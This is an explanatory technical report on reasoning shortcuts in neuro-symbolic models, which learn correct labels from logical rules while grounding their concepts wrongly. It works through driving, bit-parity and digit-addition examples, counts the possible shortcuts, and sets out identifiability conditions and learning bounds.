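# Reasoning shortcuts in neuro-symbolic models trained with logical constraints

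## Neuro-symbolic models, concepts and what a reasoning shortcut is

Neuro-symbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from raw data such as images, with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to discrete facts. In one common design, a neural network extracts a few human-named properties from the input, and fixed logical rules then turn those properties into an answer. This design is attractive because the answer should obey the rules and a person can check which properties led to it. A reasoning shortcut is a failure in which the answers are right and the rules hold, but the properties the network extracts don't have the meanings their names suggest.

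*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates neuro-symbolic (NeSy) predictors with a driving task simplified from BDD-OIA, a dataset of dashcam images. A car's model receives an image and must output "stop" or "go", which is the *label*. It first predicts *concepts*, which are named properties of the image, here whether there is a pedestrian and whether there is a red light. (The paper's version also has a green light, which changes nothing below.) The *concept extractor* is the neural network that maps an image $x$ to a probability distribution $p(c \mid x)$ over concept vectors $c$, here the four combinations of the two concepts. The *prior knowledge*, or K, is the rule that engineers write in advance: the car stops if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The *inference layer* applies K to the concepts to produce the label.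 The concept extractor and the inference layer together form the NeSy predictor.

Training normally supervises only the label. Annotators mark each image "stop" or "go" but not the pedestrians and red lights in it, because annotating every concept in every image is expensive. A concept's *grounding* is the link between its name and whatever activates it, and here the model has to learn that link from the stop and go labels.

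### From concepts to a label

In the probabilistic version of the design, the probability of a label is the total probability of all concept vectors that are consistent with it under K:

$$p(y \mid x; K) = \frac{1}{Z_x} \sum_{c} \mathbb{1}\{(c, y) \models K\}\; p(c \mid x)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when $c$ and $y$ together satisfy K and 0 otherwise, and $Z_x$ rescales the results so that they sum to 1. In the driving task $Z_x = 1$, since K allows exactly one label for each concept vector.

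Suppose the extractor gives a red light probability 0.9 and a pedestrian probability 0.2 on some image, and treats the two as independent.

| Pedestrian | Red light | Probability | Label under K |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | go |
| no | yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | stop |
| yes | no | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | stop |
| yes | yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | stop |

"Stop" gets 0.72 + 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.92 and "go" gets 0.08. Training maximises the log-probability of the correct label, so if the correct label is "stop", the loss on this image is −ln 0.92, about 0.083. The loss depends only on the total of the three "stop" rows, so moving probability between them doesn't change it.

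The gradients make matters a little worse. A small increase in the red-light probability raises the probability of "stop" by 0.8 times as much, while the same increase for the pedestrian raises it by only 0.1 times as much. Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2018), in *DeepProbLog*, work through a game with the same structure, in which a player wins if either of two coins shows heads or a ball drawn from an urn is red, and the networks that read the coins learn only from wins and losses. With heads at 0.9 and 0.2 for the two coins, the gradients are 0.4 and 0.05, again eight to one. On a "stop" image, training therefore pushes hardest on whichever concept already has the higher probability, even if it is not in the picture, so an extractor that leans towards "red light" on an image of a pedestrian is pushed further that way by training on that image.

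### Four ways of using K

The literature on reasoning shortcuts concentrates on four architectures, which differ in where K enters.

DeepProbLog computes the sum above during both training and testing. Because the number of concept vectors can grow exponentially with the number of concepts, it first compiles K into a circuit that is often much smaller. Any label that contradicts K gets probability zero.

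The Semantic Loss turns the same sum into a penalty. A network outputs both the concepts and the label, and the training loss includes the negative log of the probability that the concepts are consistent with the correct label. At test time the network predicts without K, so its output may violate the rules on new images.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which truth is a degree between 0 and 1 and arithmetic operations replace "and", "or" and "not". Training raises the degree to which the predicted concepts and the correct label satisfy K. At test time, the model takes the most probable concept vector and picks the label that best satisfies K.

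Abductive Learning takes the extractor's most probable concept vector, searches for the nearest vector that yields the correct label under K, and trains the extractor on that vector as if a person had supplied it. If the extractor finds neither a pedestrian nor a red light in a "stop" image, "pedestrian only" and "red light only" are each one change away, and nothing in K favors either one.

The four architectures can disagree when concepts are uncertain. For the values 0.9 and 0.2, the probabilistic sum gives "stop" 0.92, whereas a fuzzy logic that reads "or" as the larger of two values gives 0.9. These differences disappear once the extractor puts all its probability on a single concept vector. The sum then keeps one nonzero term, fuzzy operations on 0 and 1 reduce to the ordinary truth table, and Abductive Learning just applies K to the vector. The Semantic Loss fits this pattern less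 directly, because its network predicts the label separately. But Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, point out that DeepProbLog's reasoning layer has the same effect on the concept network as the Semantic Loss, and a network that drives both the penalty and the label error to zero outputs the label that K assigns. So if a set of confident, wrong concepts yields correct labels in one of these architectures, it does so in all of them, and switching architecture does not solve the problem.

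### The definition, and why training cannot see the error

Informally, a reasoning shortcut occurs when a predictor reaches accurate labels that comply with K while grounding its concepts incorrectly. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, make this exact. Write $G$ for the true concepts, $p^*(G \mid X)$ for their true distribution given the input, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the average log-probability of the correct labels on the training set $\mathcal{D}$. A reasoning shortcut is a concept distribution $p_\theta(C \mid X)$ such that

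$$\mathcal{L}(p_\theta, \mathcal{D}, K) = \max_{\theta'} \mathcal{L}(p_{\theta'}, \mathcal{D}, K) \quad\text{and}\quad p_\theta(C \mid X) \not\equiv p^*(G \mid X).$$

The definition requires maximal likelihood to exclude badly trained models. A model below the maximum may also have poor concepts, but better optimisation or more examples can still improve it, whereas the labels provide no further correction once a model reaches the maximum.

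Two faulty models of the driving task meet the definition. One swaps the concepts, so that "pedestrian" fires on red lights and "red light" fires on pedestrians. The other merges them, so that "red light" fires on either and "pedestrian" never fires.

| True pedestrian | True red light | Correct label | Swapping model predicts | Its label | Merging model predicts | Its label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
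| no | no | go | neither | go | neither | go |
| no | yes | stop | pedestrian | stop | red light | stop |
| yes | no | stop | red light | stop | red light | stop |
| yes | yes | stop | both | stop | red light | stop |

All three label columns agree in every row. The table also covers every situation that can arise, so a larger or more varied training set would only repeat rows that both faulty models already label correctly. Some conceptual errors do produce wrong labels. A model that recognises red lights but never detects pedestrians outputs "go" in the third row, and training penalises it.

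The *concept remapping* α of such a model is the function from true concept values to predicted ones. It is the identity for a correct model and exchanges the two entries for the swapping model. Both faulty models send each true combination to exactly one predicted combination, which makes them *deterministic* shortcuts. A wrong α is a shortcut if, for every true combination that occurs in the training data (the *support*), K gives the predicted combination the same label as the true one. In the 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues apply the term "shortcut" to α instead of the extractor, so it also covers a model whose concepts are right on every combination in the support but wrong on one absent from training.

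The labels do not steer training away from a wrong solution, but this does not prove that training will reach one. An experiment in *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019), the extended version of the 2018 work, gives some idea of how often it does. Each image showed two different coins, the label was "same" or "different", and two networks had to read one coin each. Four solutions fit the labels equally well, since either network can take either coin and both networks can swap heads and tails together. Out of 100 runs, 56 found no solution, 11 found the intended one and 33 found another that was logically equivalent. The intended solution therefore made up a quarter of the 44 successful runs, as expected if all four solutions were equally likely. Adding ten examples that also gave heads or tails for one of the coins raised the rate of the intended outcome to 92%. The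 coin images were synthetic, so the rates may be different for real photographs.

### Three other faults that look similar

In machine learning, "shortcut" has long meant a spurious correlation, where a feature occurs with the label in the training data but isn't a reason for it. If most "stop" images happened to show dusk, a network could learn to stop in the dark. Daylight images of red lights would expose the mistake, and adding them to the training set would help correct it. The swapping model doesn't rely on a spurious correlation. It responds to pedestrians and red lights, which are the real reasons to stop, but labels each as the other. Marconato and colleagues found reasoning shortcuts even with large, unbiased training sets. Neuro-symbolic models can also learn spurious correlations, but balancing the data to address these may not remove reasoning shortcuts.

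Noisy labels lower a model's label accuracy, so their effect is easier to see than that of a reasoning shortcut, which arises even when every label is correct and leaves label accuracy intact. *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* reports a test in which a model learned to add two handwritten digits from training data in which random numbers replaced some of the sums. With 60% of the labels replaced, accuracy on clean test data fell from 97.20% to 92.90%. A version of the program with an explicit term for noise reached 94.12% and estimated the share of noisy labels at 0.618.

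Wrong rules can cause the same confusion between concepts for a different reason. Suppose the engineers forget pedestrians and write "stop if and only if there is a red light". Images with a pedestrian but no red light are still labelled "stop", and the model can fit them only by predicting "red light" when it sees a pedestrian. Once the rule is corrected, the model no longer has to make this mistake. The definition of a reasoning shortcut assumes that K is already correct, so there is no faulty rule to fix.

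The phrase has a different meaning in research on question answering, where Jiang and Bansal applied it in 2019 to models that answer two-step questions by matching keywords. For example, when asked in which city of the Orange Free State the writer of *The Lord of the Rings* was born, such a model can answer "Bloemfontein" from "Orange Free State" alone, without identifying Tolkien. That model skips an inference, whereas the shortcuts in this report involve correct inference from wrongly grounded concepts.

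### What survives, what breaks, and how to tell

A model that has learned a reasoning shortcut still predicts labels accurately, as long as new inputs resemble the training data. Its predictions also still comply with the rules, because DeepProbLog and Abductive Learning choose a label that satisfies K together with the predicted concepts, whatever those concepts represent. Marconato and colleagues conclude that shortcuts do not make a predictor unusable when users need only accurate, compliant labels.

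People usually want more than correct decisions from a model with named concepts. When a pedestrian steps onto the road, the swapping model stops, but its explanation cites a red light that isn't there. An engineer who reads this explanation is misled about a correct decision. The concepts may also cause errors when reused with a new rule that treats them differently. For example, an ambulance allowed to cross red lights in an emergency could mistake pedestrians for a red light and drive on towards them.

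Label metrics cannot detect any of this, so evaluation has to compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. *Label accuracy* is the share of images whose label the model predicts correctly, and *concept accuracy* is the share for which it predicts a given concept correctly. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases the model finds), and it applies to both labels and concepts. As an example, an invented test set of 100 images has 40 with neither a pedestrian nor a red light, 30 with only a red light, 20 with only a pedestrian and 10 with both.

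| Model | Label accuracy | Label F1 ("stop") | Pedestrian accuracy | Pedestrian F1 | Red-light accuracy | Red-light F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Swapping | 100% | 1.00 | 50% | 0.29 | 50% | 0.29 |
| Merging | 100% | 1.00 | 70% | 0.00 | 80% | 0.80 |

Concept accuracy alone can be misleading. The merging model never detects a pedestrian, yet it scores 70% because 70 of the images contain none. Its F1 is zero, which reflects the failure. The drawback of both metrics is that they require concept annotations in the test set, and the shortcut was possible because such annotations were missing during training.

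### Where the name comes from

The underlying worry predates these models. In 1990 Stevan Harnad posed the *symbol grounding problem* of how the symbols in a formal system can have meanings of their own, rather than meanings borrowed from the people who interpret the system. He distinguished discrimination, which assigns different symbols to different things, from identification, which assigns each thing its proper symbol. The swapping model discriminates between pedestrians and red lights but fails to identify them, because it gives each the other's symbol.

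The issue surfaced in neuro-symbolic learning with digit addition. Manhaeve and colleagues trained DeepProbLog on pairs of handwritten digits, with only the sum as a label. They described the digit classifier's output as a latent representation and proposed reusing the classifier for arbitrary tasks involving digits, which assumes that each output class corresponds to the digit it is named after. A year later, *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* included a task where this assumption failed. Each example consisted of three digit images, the last showing the sum of the first two, with no numerical label. The network quickly learned to classify every digit as 0, because 0 + 0 = 0 satisfies the rule. The paper presented this as one of the "potential pitfalls of only providing supervision on the logic level" and countered it with an extra training term that rewards variety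 in the predicted digits. The network still collapsed when this term had a weight of 2, sometimes found the right digits at 4, and found them consistently at 8.

Marconato and colleagues named this kind of failure in 2023, in a study of models that learn a sequence of neuro-symbolic tasks. Their first theorem generalises the arithmetic of the "stop" rows. It shows that a model attains maximal likelihood if and only if, on every training example, it gives probability only to concept vectors that satisfy K together with the correct label. The true concepts always meet this condition, but other concept vectors may meet it too. Later that year, Marconato and colleagues added the formal definition and a formula that counts the deterministic solutions a task admits.

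## Parity of bits and the count of wrong concept mappings

The *parity* of a group of bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise. For two bits, parity is the logical operation XOR ("exclusive or"), written ⊕. In the neuro-symbolic version of this task, the input shows the bits, the concepts are their values, and the label is their parity. Both (0,0) and (1,1) have parity 0, while (0,1) and (1,0) have parity 1, so the bits cannot be determined from the label alone. The task is small enough that a person can count every shortcut by hand, and the same counting method works for larger tasks.

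### What the count assumes about the data

Marconato and colleagues assume that each training example starts from a true concept vector $g$ and a style $s$, such as the handwriting of the bits. Together these produce the image $x$, and K determines the label from $g$.

They then make two assumptions. First, the concepts must be recoverable from the input, so the map from $(g, s)$ to $x$ is invertible and each image belongs to exactly one concept vector. A smudged bit that could be a 0 or a 1 violates this. Second, K must give each concept vector exactly one label, $\beta(g)$. Parity does this, with $\beta(0,1) = 1$ for example, but a traffic rule that permits both stopping and going at an amber light does not.

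The analysis also assumes that K is correct, that the model has the right list of concepts, and that training data are unlimited (guarantees for finite training sets need a separate theory). These conditions are deliberately favorable, so that noise or a small sample cannot explain any shortcuts that still occur.

### From extractors to concept remappings

A concept extractor works on images, of which there are infinitely many, so listing all possible extractors is hopeless. The concept remapping α reduces each of them to a small table. For an extractor $p(C \mid x)$, the general definition is

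$$\alpha(g) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p^*(X \mid g)}\big[\,p(C \mid x)\,\big],$$

which is the extractor's average output over all images whose true concepts are $g$. In general $\alpha(g)$ is a probability distribution over predicted concept vectors, which for a deterministic shortcut puts everything on a single vector.

An average of probabilities can equal 1 only if almost every term equals 1. So if α sends (0,1) to (1,0) with certainty, the extractor must predict (1,0) on every image of (0,1). Each deterministic α therefore corresponds to exactly one extractor on the training images, so counting these α gives the number of such extractors.

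This no longer holds once α is uncertain. Suppose α maps (0,1) to (0,1) or (1,0) with probability one half each. The table is the same whether the extractor is undecided about every such image or reads thin handwriting correctly and thick handwriting backwards.

### The counting theorem

A model is optimal, giving every correct label probability 1, exactly when it uses only concept vectors to which K assigns that label. For a deterministic extractor with remapping α, this means that $\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$ for every $g$ in the support. Counting the maps that pass this test, and subtracting the identity because it is the correct solution, gives the number of deterministic shortcuts:

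$$\sum_{\alpha \in \mathcal{A}} \mathbb{1}\Big\{ \beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g) \ \text{ for all } g \in \mathrm{supp}(G) \Big\} \;-\; 1$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of deterministic maps that the extractor can represent. The 2023 theorem has no "−1", so its count includes the correct solution. Marconato and colleagues subtract that solution in the 2026 overview, so a count of just 1 means that training can learn a wrong mapping.

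The formula also shows what an engineer could change. Prior knowledge determines β, which sets how many concept vectors share a label. The support sets the range of $g$, and each extra combination in the data adds a constraint on α. The training objective supplies the condition inside the braces, and an additional loss term, such as a penalty for wrong concepts on annotated images, would add another. The architecture of the extractor determines $\mathcal{A}$.

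### Two bits, three bits and a road

With two bits there are four concept vectors, and a map can send each of them to any of the four, so there are 4⁴ = 256 maps. To preserve labels, a map must send each even vector, (0,0) and (1,1), to an even vector and each odd vector to an odd one. Each vector then has two options, which leaves 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 maps, of which 15 are shortcuts.

| True bits | Parity | Correct map | Both bits flipped | Parity in the second bit |
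|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | (0,0) | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| (0,1) | 1 | (0,1) | (1,0) | (0,1) |
| (1,0) | 1 | (1,0) | (0,1) | (0,1) |
| (1,1) | 0 | (1,1) | (0,0) | (0,0) |

The last column shows a particularly complete failure, because the network computes the parity itself. The first predicted bit is always 0 and the second equals the label, so applying K just returns the second bit, since 0 ⊕ y = y.

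The same argument covers any task with full support and an unrestricted extractor. If $n_y$ concept vectors have label $y$, each of them can go to any of the $n_y$, which gives $n_y^{\,n_y}$ possibilities for that label. The total number of label-preserving maps is the product over all labels:

$$\prod_{y} n_y^{\,n_y}$$

Marconato, Teso and Passerini derived this product before the general theorem, in the short paper *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023). For three bits, each parity has four vectors, so there are 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 maps, of which 65,535 are shortcuts. For four bits, there are 8¹⁶ maps, about 280 trillion.

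In the driving task with a pedestrian and a red light, one combination means "go" and three mean "stop". The product is 1 × 3³ = 27, so the swapping and merging models are only two of 26 deterministic shortcuts. Two-bit parity also has four concept vectors and two labels, but it has fewer shortcuts because each label has two vectors, whereas three share the "stop" label here. For the full BDD-OIA dataset, with 21 concepts, Marconato and colleagues find 280 combinations that lead to "stop" alone, so that one label contributes a factor of 280²⁸⁰, a number with 686 digits.

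The product equals 1 only if every label has exactly one concept vector. So if nothing restricts the extractor, the labels determine the concepts only in that case. Few useful tasks are like this, since rules are usually meant to reduce many situations to a few decisions.

Combinations missing from the training set increase the number of shortcuts. Suppose the two-bit training set contains no image of (1,1). The other three vectors still have two options each, but (1,1) can now map to any of the four, so 2³ × 4 = 32 maps pass the test and 31 of them are shortcuts. Three of the 31 are correct on all the training data and wrong only on (1,1).

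### Restricting what the extractor can do

Most of the 65,535 shortcuts for three bits depend on an extractor that uses all the bits together to predict each one. A *disentangled* extractor can't do this, because it predicts each concept from the corresponding true concept alone. The map therefore splits into separate maps, $\alpha(g_1, g_2, g_3) = (\alpha_1(g_1), \alpha_2(g_2), \alpha_3(g_3))$.

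A function from one bit to one bit can only keep the bit, flip it, always return 0, or always return 1. With full support, a constant function fails because changing the true bit changes the correct parity but not the predicted one. Each bit must therefore be kept or flipped. Each flip reverses the predicted parity, so a map preserves the label exactly when it flips an even number of bits. For two bits, the only shortcut is to flip both, since flipping neither is the correct mapping. For three bits, there are three shortcuts, one for each pair of bits that can be flipped.

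A stronger restriction is to use the same function for every bit, as happens when one network reads each bit in turn. The function must then flip all the bits or none. Flipping two bits leaves their parity unchanged, so the shortcut in the fourth column of the table remains, as Marconato and colleagues also find. Flipping three bits reverses the parity, so with three bits no shortcut remains.

| Number of bits | Shortcuts, unrestricted extractor | Shortcuts, one map per bit | Shortcuts, one shared map |
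|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 65,535 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ | 7 | 1 |

The last column alternates between 1 and 0 as bits are added, so a shared network makes parity safe only when the number of bits is odd.

With a shared map α and three bits, two suitable combinations out of the eight are enough training data to determine α. The vector (0,0,0) requires α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(0) = 0, which forces α(0) = 0, and (0,0,1) then forces α(1) = 1. If the data contained only (0,0,0) and vectors with two 1s, the two copies of α(1) would cancel and the network could read every bit as 0.

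For larger tasks with restricted extractors, the count usually has no short formula, and researchers leave it to model-counting software.

### Mixtures of shortcuts

The count so far excludes models that spread probability over several concept vectors. Such models are easy to construct for methods based on the probabilistic sum. Suppose two concept distributions $p_1$ and $p_2$ each give the correct label probability 1. Because the sum is linear, their *convex combination* $\lambda p_1 + (1-\lambda) p_2$, a weighted average with λ between 0 and 1, gives the correct label probability λ + (1 − λ) = 1, so it is also optimal.

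With two bits, for example, a model could mix the correct map with weight 0.7 and the map that flips both bits with weight 0.3. On an image of (0,1), it gives probability 0.7 to (0,1) and 0.3 to (1,0). Both have odd parity, so the loss is zero. Since the mixing weight λ can take any value between 0 and 1, a single deterministic shortcut yields infinitely many uncertain ones.

Marconato and colleagues also prove the converse, that under their two assumptions every optimum of a probabilistic method is a mixture of deterministic optima. An optimal model gives no probability to any concept vector with the wrong label, so each vector it uses would also be acceptable on its own.

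DeepProbLog and the Semantic Loss can't represent all of these mixtures, because they normally predict each concept independently given the image. In an equal mixture of (0,1) and (1,0), each bit is 1 with probability 0.5. A model with independent bits then spreads the probability evenly over all four vectors, including the even ones, so the probability of the correct label drops to 0.5. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so an optimal model with independent bits has to assign every bit of every image a probability of 0 or 1. In the driving task, by contrast, a model can assign probability 1 to the red light and an intermediate probability to the pedestrian, because "stop" is correct either way.

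Logic Tensor Networks share the deterministic shortcuts, but their fuzzy operators may penalise a mixture. For the rule "$C_1$ or $C_2$", the default operator computes $a + b - ab$, where $a$ and $b$ are the two concepts' degrees of truth. The vectors (1,0) and (0,1) both satisfy the rule completely. Mixing them with weight λ gives the degrees λ and 1 − λ, and the rule's truth becomes 1 − λ + λ², which is 0.75 for an equal mixture. The operator receives only these two degrees, which do not encode the fact that exactly one of the concepts is true.

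### When zero deterministic shortcuts means no shortcuts

It would be convenient if an engineer could count the deterministic shortcuts, find none and stop worrying about the uncertain ones. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, identify a condition on the inference layer that allows this, which they call *extremality*. Write $\delta_c$ for the distribution that puts all its probability on concept vector $c$, and $\beta(q)_y$ for the probability that the layer gives to label $y$ when it receives a concept distribution $q$. Extremality requires that, for any two vectors $c$ and $c'$ with different most probable labels and any λ strictly between 0 and 1,

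$$\max_y \beta\big(\lambda \delta_c + (1-\lambda)\delta_{c'}\big)_y \;<\; \max\Big(\max_y \beta(\delta_c)_y,\ \max_y \beta(\delta_{c'})_y\Big).$$

In other words, hedging between concept vectors that lead to different labels must lower confidence in the label. The probabilistic sum satisfies this condition. If it receives (0,0) with weight λ and (0,1) with weight 1 − λ, the more probable parity gets the larger of the two weights, which is below 1. Logic Tensor Networks also satisfy it when their operators come from t-norms, the standard family of fuzzy conjunctions. The inequality must be strict, as it is in the 2026 overview. The February 2025 preprint has "≤", which every layer would satisfy, because the right-hand side is 1 under the assumption that K gives each vector one certain label.

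By the theorem, every model with maximal likelihood predicts the true concepts if the concepts are recoverable, each concept vector has one label, the layer satisfies extremality, and there are no deterministic shortcuts. This property is called *identifiability*. Bortolotti and colleagues prove identifiability for a wider class of models, which may also learn their rules, and their count of shortcuts reduces to the one above when the rules are fixed.

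The reasoning is simplest for an unrestricted extractor. Suppose the count of deterministic shortcuts is zero, but an optimal model gives some probability to a wrong vector $c$ on images whose true vector is $g$. If $c$ and $g$ have the same label, then the map that sends $g$ to $c$ and leaves every other vector unchanged is a deterministic shortcut, which contradicts the zero count. If they have different labels, then by extremality, splitting probability between them lowers the probability of the correct label, which contradicts the model's optimality. So all the probability must be on $g$.

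Each assumption is necessary, and it is useful to see what happens when one of them fails.

If the concepts cannot be recovered from the input, as when a bit is smudged, even a perfect reader would be unsure of them. The correct model's remapping is then no longer the identity, so the formula compares every candidate with the wrong target.

The count can miss shortcuts when a concept vector allows more than one label. Suppose the only concept is the colour of a traffic light, where red means "stop", green means "go", and amber allows either, each in half of the cases. The three colours have different label distributions, so the only deterministic map that fits the data is the identity, and the count of wrong maps is zero. But a model can also reach maximal likelihood without ever predicting amber, by giving red and green equal probability whenever the light is amber. This shortcut is not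 a mixture of deterministic ones, because always predicting red for amber, or always green, would not be optimal. Removing deterministic shortcuts therefore does not remove it. Marconato and colleagues prove that such optima can exist whenever some concept vector allows more than one label, and that in some tasks they may be the only optima.

An inference layer violates extremality if it first rounds to the most probable concept vector and then applies K. On every image, an extractor could assign probability 0.6 to the true vector and 0.4 to a vector with a different label. After rounding, the layer would still predict the correct label with probability 1, so the training loss would not penalize the error in the concept probabilities.

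### An experiment with every combination in the training data

The count shows which wrong solutions exist, but a trained network might still avoid them. Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks do so on three-bit parity and on the addition of two handwritten digits. The training sets contained all eight combinations of bits for parity and all 100 pairs of digits for addition.

In the parity task, the network received the true bits as input instead of an image. It only had to copy them, so difficulty with perception could not explain a wrong answer. For each method, the researchers trained models from different random starting points until 30 reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, then counted how many of these near-optimal models had learned a shortcut. They repeated the procedure with disentangled extractors.

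| Task | Extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits | unrestricted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity of three bits | disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digit addition | unrestricted | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Digit addition | disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(The 82.9% can't be a whole number of models out of 30, since 25 would be 83.3%, so that cell probably rests on a slightly different number of runs.)

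These are shares of the successful models, not of all training runs. None of the successful models with an unrestricted extractor learned to copy three bits. Marconato and colleagues had found the same in their earlier short paper. DeepProbLog solved three-bit parity with wrong bits, and did so again when they added a loss term for reconstructing the input. That term still leaves 4! × 4! = 576 maps that preserve the labels.

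The result for addition shows that the count should not be read as a probability. With an unrestricted extractor, the number of label-preserving maps has 79 digits. If training picked one at random, it would almost never pick the correct one, yet about one in six of the Semantic Loss models avoided a shortcut. Something about the network or the images must favor some solutions over others, and the formula leaves this out.

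Marconato and colleagues define disentanglement as one map per concept. By that definition, three-bit parity still has three shortcuts, one for each pair of bits that can flip together, so the definition alone doesn't explain the 0% for disentangled extractors. But in the appendix, their derivation for this task applies the same α to all three bits, and the extractor is a linear layer with a weight and a bias. With this shared map, the count is zero. With separate maps, or with four bits, the theory no longer rules out shortcuts, and the experiment doesn't measure how often they would appear.

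For addition, the disentangled model likewise used one network to read each digit image separately. Sharing the network rules out wrong mappings regardless of parity, because the training set includes pairs of equal digits. A pair of 7s requires α(7) + α(7) = 14, so α(7) must be 7, and the same argument holds for every other digit.

Both tasks suit this remedy unusually well, since their concepts are all of one kind and appear in separate places. In the driving task, separate maps for pedestrians and red lights would be enough, with no sharing. The label "go" on an empty road forces both maps to send "absent" to "absent". The label "stop" for a pedestrian alone then forces the pedestrian map to send "present" to "present", and "stop" for a red light alone does the same for the red-light map, so all 26 shortcuts disappear. An extractor with separate maps is hard to build, however, because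 pedestrians and traffic lights share one image and can appear almost anywhere in it, so an engineer can't cut the image in two and give each concept its own half.

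## Learning digits from their sums

In digit addition, unlike in the road scene, one classifier can process each image separately. It can then learn all ten digits from the sums alone, and several theorems give the conditions for this and the number of examples needed.

### Four sums and four digits

In a toy version from Marconato and colleagues, the training set has only two examples. One shows a 4 and a 5 with the label 9, and the other shows a 3 and a 2 with the label 5. With one deterministic map α for single digits, as before, the labels require

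$$\alpha(4) + \alpha(5) = 9, \qquad \alpha(3) + \alpha(2) = 5.$$

Reading every digit correctly satisfies both 2 + 3 = 5 and 4 + 5 = 9, but so does reading 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. Six ordered pairs of digits add up to 5 and ten add up to 9, so 60 readings fit the data and 59 of them are wrong. Using the same classifier for every image doesn't rule out any of the wrong ones yet, because no digit appears in more than one place.

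Two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, change this.

| Images | Label | Sum under the wrong reading |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 5 | 9 | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| 3 and 2 | 5 | 1 + 4 = 5 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| 5 and 3 | 8 | 6 + 1 = 7 |

The pair of 5s requires 2α(5) = 10, so α(5) = 5. The first example then gives α(4) = 4, the last gives α(3) = 3, and the second gives α(2) = 2, which leaves only the correct reading.

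Most of the work here comes from the pair of 5s. Without it, the other three examples still allow six readings, because raising α(5) by 1 can be offset by lowering α(4) and α(3) by 1 and raising α(2) by 1. A pair of equal digits prevents this, since both readings move in the same direction. (It isn't the only thing that works. The three sums 2 + 3 = 5, 3 + 5 = 8 and 2 + 5 = 7 also have a single solution.)

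### A condition on repeated concepts

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, turn the role of equal digits into a general condition. In their setting, each example contains k items, such as k digit images, which are independent draws from the same distribution. One classifier reads every item, and a known rule β turns the k true concepts into the label. The rule is *k-unambiguous* if repeated concepts give distinct labels:

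$$c \neq c' \;\Longrightarrow\; \beta(c, \dots, c) \neq \beta(c', \dots, c').$$

Addition satisfies this because 2α(g) = 2g forces α(g) = g for every digit $g$, as it did for the 5s. Multiplication also satisfies it, because different digits have different squares. Two-bit XOR does not, because 0 ⊕ 0 and 1 ⊕ 1 are both 0, which allows the shortcut that flips every bit.

The condition ignores all mixed pairs, such as 3 and 8, because Wang and colleagues ask for a guarantee that holds for every distribution of images. One possible distribution always produces the same image. Every training example then consists of k copies of that image, and if a wrong reading gives the same label on those copies, no amount of data will correct it. So the condition is necessary. It is also sufficient, essentially because independent draws produce repeats. For example, if a tenth of all images show a 7, about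 one pair in a hundred is a pair of 7s.

### From wrong sums to misread digits

A real classifier makes some mistakes, so a useful guarantee has to connect the two error rates. Let the *label risk* $R_Y$ be the probability that the predicted label is wrong, and the *concept risk* $R_C$ the probability that the classifier misreads a random item. For k-unambiguous rules, Wang and colleagues prove that

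$$R_C \le O\big(R_Y^{1/k}\big) \quad \text{as } R_Y \to 0.$$

A short calculation shows where the root comes from. Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability that a random image shows $i$ and the classifier reads it as $j$. Since the items are independent, all k of them show $i$ and get the reading $j$ with probability $p_{ij}^k$. In that case the condition makes the label wrong. Adding up over all possible confusions between $n$ concept values gives

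$$R_Y \;\ge\; \sum_{i \ne j} p_{ij}^k \;\ge\; \frac{R_C^{\,k}}{(n(n-1))^{k-1}},$$

where the last step uses the fact that, for a given total, the sum of k-th powers is smallest when all the terms are equal.

With ten digits and k = 2, this becomes $R_C \le \sqrt{90\,R_Y}$. A label risk of 1% only guarantees a concept risk below 95%, which is close to useless. At a label risk of 0.01%, the bound falls to 9.5%.

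The square root is necessary. Suppose the task is to multiply two digits, 90% of the images show a 0 and the rest show a 1, and the classifier reads every 1 as a 2. Any product that includes a 0 is still 0, so the label is wrong only when both images show a 1, which happens in 1% of examples. The classifier misreads 10% of the images, and 0.1 is the square root of 0.01.

The number of training examples follows the same pattern. A number that grows as $1/\varepsilon^k$, up to logarithmic factors and a constant, is sufficient to reach a concept risk below ε with high probability. For k = 2, halving the target risk multiplies this number by about four, and lowering it from 10% to 1% multiplies it by about a hundred. The bound also contains a factor $n^{2k-2}$, which is 100 for pairs of digits, and a measure of how many different classifiers the network can represent. The value of its universal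 constant is not given, so the theorem shows how the number of examples grows but can't be used to calculate it.

### Why addition is easier than the general bound

The square-root bound is too loose for addition, because misreading exactly one of two digits always makes the sum wrong. Wang and colleagues call a rule *1-unambiguous* if there is a position where changing the concept always changes the label. They prove that when a rule is both 1-unambiguous and k-unambiguous, the concept risk shrinks in proportion to the label risk, and the number of examples needed grows only as 1/ε.

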